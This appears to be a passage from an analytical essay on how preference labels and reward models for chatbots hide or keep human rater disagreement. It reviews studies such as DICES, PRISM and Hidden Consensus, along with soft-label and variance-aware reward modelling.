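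In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each of several hundred responses and response pairs. Scores from reward models and AI judges correlated less with the average human rating where people disagreed. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because widely spread ratings tend to average near the middle of the scale, and correlations shrink when the averages hardly differ. The score-gap test is therefore better evidence that reward models don't capture disagreement.

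A single label can also make a model look wrong when it isn't. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a recording for which two emotions get the same number of listener votes. The developer has to pick one as the label, and a model that chooses the other is marked wrong.

### Who is on the panel

The label also depends on who the raters are. Suppose a developer draws a panel at random from a pool in which 30% of the raters belong to a group that sees a question differently from everyone else.

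| Panel size | No member from the group | Group has a majority of seats |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 22% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 9 | 4% | 10% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 5% |

A larger panel is more likely to include someone from the group but less likely to adopt the group's view. In 42% of nine-member panels, the group has one or two seats, too few to count as disagreement under the classic RAND/UCLA rule, which requires at least three members on each side. In 53%, it has three to six seats, and the verdict would be "uncertain" if the group and the other members rated at opposite ends of the scale. A majority vote would pick a winner in all these panels without showing the disagreement. A developer who wants the group's view to count under the RAND/UCLA rule could reserve three of the nine seats for it, much as medical panels fix their mix of specialties.

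### Group differences in feedback data

The table assumes that everyone in a group thinks alike, but people in real groups differ. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared each rater's labels with the majority's. When 82 people marked whether texts expressed disgust, 27 had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. About a third of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive or negative also had very low agreement with the majority label. The prevalence problem may partly explain the disgust result, because disgust is probably rare in ordinary text.

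In the positive-or-negative task, White raters' average kappa with the majority was 0.42 and Black raters' was 0.37. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). Agreement with the majority did not differ significantly between men and women, or among conservatives, moderates and liberals. The majority label therefore represented many individual raters badly, but race explained little about which raters those were.

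In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) looked for group differences in how people rate chatbot safety. They recruited raters of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups, and also had safety experts label every conversation. One expert gave a label with a written reason, and a pool of five checked it. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. On 30%, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", and on 4% it was the other way round.

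Those experts also write the guidelines for raters, so the gap could mean that the experts recognise dangers the public misses, or that company policy is stricter than public opinion. A developer with only one of the two labels would not know the gap existed. The group that looked most united also depended on the measure, as Latine raters agreed most by a reliability coefficient, while White raters had the largest share choosing the most common answer.

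*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records how 1,500 people born in 75 countries scored the replies of 21 chatbots they talked to. The ranking of the chatbots depended on who was scoring. One model ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. The researchers also simulated letting 100 Americans choose one chatbot for the whole country. When all 100 were White, their choice tended to suit the population slightly better on average than the choice of a representative 100, but non-White people were worse off. Someone who saw only the average would prefer the all-White sample and miss this difference.

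Americans chose even the most popular chatbot first only 45% of the time, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. But 45% is well above the roughly 25% expected from a random pick, since people chose among up to four replies. Some of the movement in the rankings was noise, because different random samples of 100 people often reordered the top ten.

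Later studies also found real but limited group differences. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot replies about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. But people within each group also disagreed about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other groups. In PluriHarms, too, personal traits explained very little of the variation in scores.

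### Several acceptable answers and one winner

A label can conceal agreement as well as disagreement. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to introduce "preference-validity compression", which means replacing a set of responses that people accept for different good reasons with the single response that gets the most support. The other responses then look like failures, although people may have found nothing wrong with them.

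To test how often this happens, they wrote prompts on subjects that Malaysians argue about online, such as religion, language and working life. Three AI models each wrote one response to every prompt. Three participants per prompt then marked each response acceptable or unacceptable and gave a reason. They could accept all, some or none of the responses. The final data covered 107 prompts and 20 participants.

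On 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants, so a single-winner label would have discarded a response with majority support. On one prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A single-winner label would have dropped the second response.

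The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. Independent random judgments, each with a 65% chance of "acceptable", would have produced almost the same results.

| Responses with majority support | Prompts in the study | Prompts expected from random acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| One | 21 | 18 |
| Two or three | 85 | 86 |

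The participants gave coherent reasons, so they weren't answering at random. But the count mostly reflects how often they accepted responses, and doesn't show that they agreed on which ones were acceptable. Chua and colleagues tried to rule out indiscriminate acceptance by showing that people who accepted more responses were no less likely to accept those with majority support, but random acceptance would produce the same result.

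They also report that the first response won 57 prompts, the second 36 and the third 14, although all three had majority support about equally often. Because 44 prompts had no unique winner, part of the first response's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties. The study was small and used prompts chosen to be divisive, and nobody trained a reward model on the results.

The rating format is more useful than the 79% figure. In 70% of their judgments, participants accepted more than one response, which a forced choice can't record. Developers could ask raters both which response is better and whether each one is acceptable. Most people would probably accept both necklace answers, but informed raters would reject the answer about the two medicines that leaves out the warning. A reward model could then learn that the losing necklace answer is only slightly worse and that the losing medical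 answer is unacceptable.

### What each method leaves out

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) classifies Delphi and majority vote as "weak" forms of perspectivism, an approach that treats raters' differing views as information. Both methods collect several views but end with one label. In the "strong" form, developers keep all the views through training and testing. Grouping Delphi with majority vote is right about the final label, but the two methods hide different information in producing it.

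| Method | What the final label leaves out | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Size of the majority, who dissented and why | Every vote, with a code for each rater |
| Latent-label model | The same, plus how much weight each rater received | Votes, reliability estimates and the raw split |
| Panel | First ratings, arguments, who changed their rating and why | Ratings from each round, comments, membership and the consensus rule |

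A latent-label model can turn a 60/40 split between careful raters into a near-certain label, so a reader could mistake the label's high probability for near-unanimous support.

A panel can conceal more disagreement than a vote does, because members can change their ratings before anyone counts them. Two nine-member panels might each begin with five votes for response A and four for B, and end with nine for A. On one panel, the votes might change because a member pointed out that B recommended a dangerous combination of medicines. On the other, the four members who preferred B might have sound reasons but give in because they are outnumbered. Both panels would produce the same label, and even a soft label calculated from the final votes would record 100% support for A in both cases. Averaging can instead produce a score that matches no rater's view, as it did with the psychiatrists.

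### Storing ratings and reasons

Keeping the first and final ratings takes almost no extra work, because the organisers already collect them. A developer who has both can see how many people changed their ratings and compare the panel's answer with a vote taken before the discussion. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends that researchers publish the individual labels beside the adjudicated ones. Prabhakaran and colleagues also ask for information about raters' backgrounds, where developers can share it responsibly. A profession, an age and a country may be enough to identify someone on a panel of nine specialists, so a developer may have to keep some of this information private.

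The ratings show that somebody disagreed, but not why. Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue one binding decision and publish the dissenting judges' opinions with it. A panel could attach a short minority statement to a contested rule or label. At the expert rate of $37.50 an hour assumed earlier, 1,000 statements taking three minutes each would cost $1,875. In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend asking ordinary raters for their reasons too, along with experiences and beliefs that may have shaped their judgment. They think this is most useful in sensitive or safety-critical work and may be unnecessary where a simple label is enough.

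A reward model trained in the usual way can't use a minority statement, so the statement's main readers are the people who revise the rules or investigate a failure. A dissent on a rule is therefore usually more useful than a dissent on one response pair, and developers could ask for statements on rules first.

### "No consensus" and soft labels

A "no consensus" label prevents a developer from presenting a split as agreement. If the developer then removes the pair from training, the chatbot will answer similar questions based on what it learned from other pairs. If long answers won most of the agreed comparisons, it may give a long answer about the necklace even though nobody chose that. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing contested items from tests because AI judges treat disputed prompts unfairly, but the test then doesn't measure how a chatbot handles disputes.

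Soft labels keep the pair in training. The developer trains the reward model to predict the share of raters who chose each response, by minimising

loss = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

where p is the share of raters who chose A and q is the model's predicted probability of A. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when q equals p, so a 60/40 split again gives a score gap of 0.41.

But with few raters, p is a poor estimate. If the public splits 60/40, three random raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, and 6% of the time they will all choose the less popular answer. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) reports a partial remedy, tested on images that many people had labelled. When only a few labels per image were available, training on the individual votes worked better than training on their average as a soft label. With the full set of votes, the two methods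 did equally well. This comparison has not been tested on chatbot responses.

Soft labels also discard the strength of preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a conversion for MultiPref in which "clearly better" and "slightly better" each count as one vote and a tie counts as half a vote for each side. If one rater finds A clearly better, another finds A slightly better, a third finds B slightly better and a fourth calls it a tie, the soft label is 62.5% for A. The label would be the same if the third rater had found B clearly better.

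Evidence on whether soft labels help is mixed. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that they have improved predictions in several settings. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexist comments in several Arabic dialects, soft labels changed which comments the model and the raters agreed on more than they changed the overall level of agreement. Models trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency model at detecting which comments divided people.

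Ali and colleagues report a much larger benefit from keeping disagreement. Chatbots trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than chatbots trained on majority labels. But each response had about three ratings, so keeping them all gave the chatbots roughly three times as many training examples, which may account for part of the gain. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the chatbots served people with minority views any better.

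### Rewards that record a spread

Zhang and colleagues built reward models that can tell general indifference from a clash between two camps, although both give a soft label of 50%. In one version, the model gives each response a mean score and a variance. The difference between two responses then has its own distribution:

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here ρ accounts for people judging similar responses similarly. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 in either direction as a strong preference.

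Suppose the mean difference is 0.3 in favour of A. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 60% of raters will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that about 20% will call it a tie, 46% will prefer A and 34% will prefer B, many of them strongly. A single-score model would store the same 0.3 in both cases.

These models predicted raters' choices as accurately as standard ones (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref). They were better at recognising contested pairs, succeeding 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is still too unreliable for deciding how to treat individual pairs, though it could help a developer choose which ones to send to more raters or to a panel. The reward models were built on a small language model from 2024, and larger models may do better.

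### Rewards for particular raters or groups

A developer can also train a model to predict each rater's label. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) reports that, on two datasets with fewer than a hundred raters each, one early model of this kind matched or outperformed models trained on majority labels.

It is hard to learn enough about each person. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who judged how pairs of sentences relate and explained every answer. From one answer and its explanation, a classifier could identify the person 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From the average of 50 answers, it succeeded 96% of the time. So people have stable habits, but it takes dozens of answers to see them clearly. Some of these habits were just writing style, such as the length of explanations, so the experiment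 doesn't show that 50 answers reveal a person's standards. Six comparisons per person, as in PrivacyAlign, would reveal far less.

Training one reward model per group requires less from each person, but it still hides disagreement within each group. Alpha among women was 0.38, so a single reward model for women would hide most of the disagreement between them. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticizes an earlier method that combined separate models of different communities for assuming that each model represented its community well, which is hard to test. The developer would also have to ask users which group they belong to, or guess.

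Using some traits is easier to justify than using others. A user who says they want short answers has stated the relevant fact directly, and no demographic category would predict that preference as accurately.

### The case against keeping every disagreement

Xu and colleagues argue that preserving human disagreement should be an end in itself, because chatbots now influence what very many people decide and believe. They would not preserve plain errors, such as misread instructions and wrong clicks, but acknowledge that these are hard to tell from real disagreement in practice. Basile and colleagues list this difficulty as an open problem.

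A soft label treats rater mistakes as differences of opinion. If all raters share the same view but each marks the wrong response by mistake one time in five, the soft label will on average record an 80/20 split. The reward model will then learn a score gap of 1.39, even though nobody disagrees about the pair. Before keeping a dissenting answer in the training target, a developer therefore needs some evidence that the rater meant it, such as the same answer on a recheck or a reason that fits the item.

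Some deliberate views should not shape safety rules either. If 60% of raters see nothing wrong with an answer that combines two dangerous medicines, their votes show that the danger isn't obvious but have no bearing on whether the combination is safe. Kirk and colleagues raise a harder question about preferences that may harm the person who holds them or conflict with other people's interests. One of their examples is wanting chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can do harm. A developer may be right to overrule such preferences, but it could abuse the power to decide which views count, and the people it excludes may know the most about a particular harm. The developer should at least say why it excluded a view and keep the original ratings, so that others can challenge the decision.

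A deployed chatbot must also choose a response when raters disagree. If it matched a 60/40 split by giving the short necklace answer 60% of the time and the long one 40% of the time, only 52% of users would get the answer they prefer (0.6² + 0.4²). Always giving the short answer would satisfy 60%. Asking "Do you want a quick answer or some detail?" could satisfy nearly everyone, though it would add a message to the conversation. Developers can use stored disagreement to identify which questions are worth asking, but training may discourage chatbots from asking them. Zhang and colleagues found that, on ambiguous prompts, an AI judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses covering several interpretations and 6.94 to responses asking for clarification.

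Asking the user what they want doesn't help when raters disagree about whether to refuse a dangerous request, because the user has already said. The developer then needs one rule for everyone, and some raters will think it wrong. If the developer records their reasons, whoever next revises the rule can check whether the harm those raters predicted has occurred.
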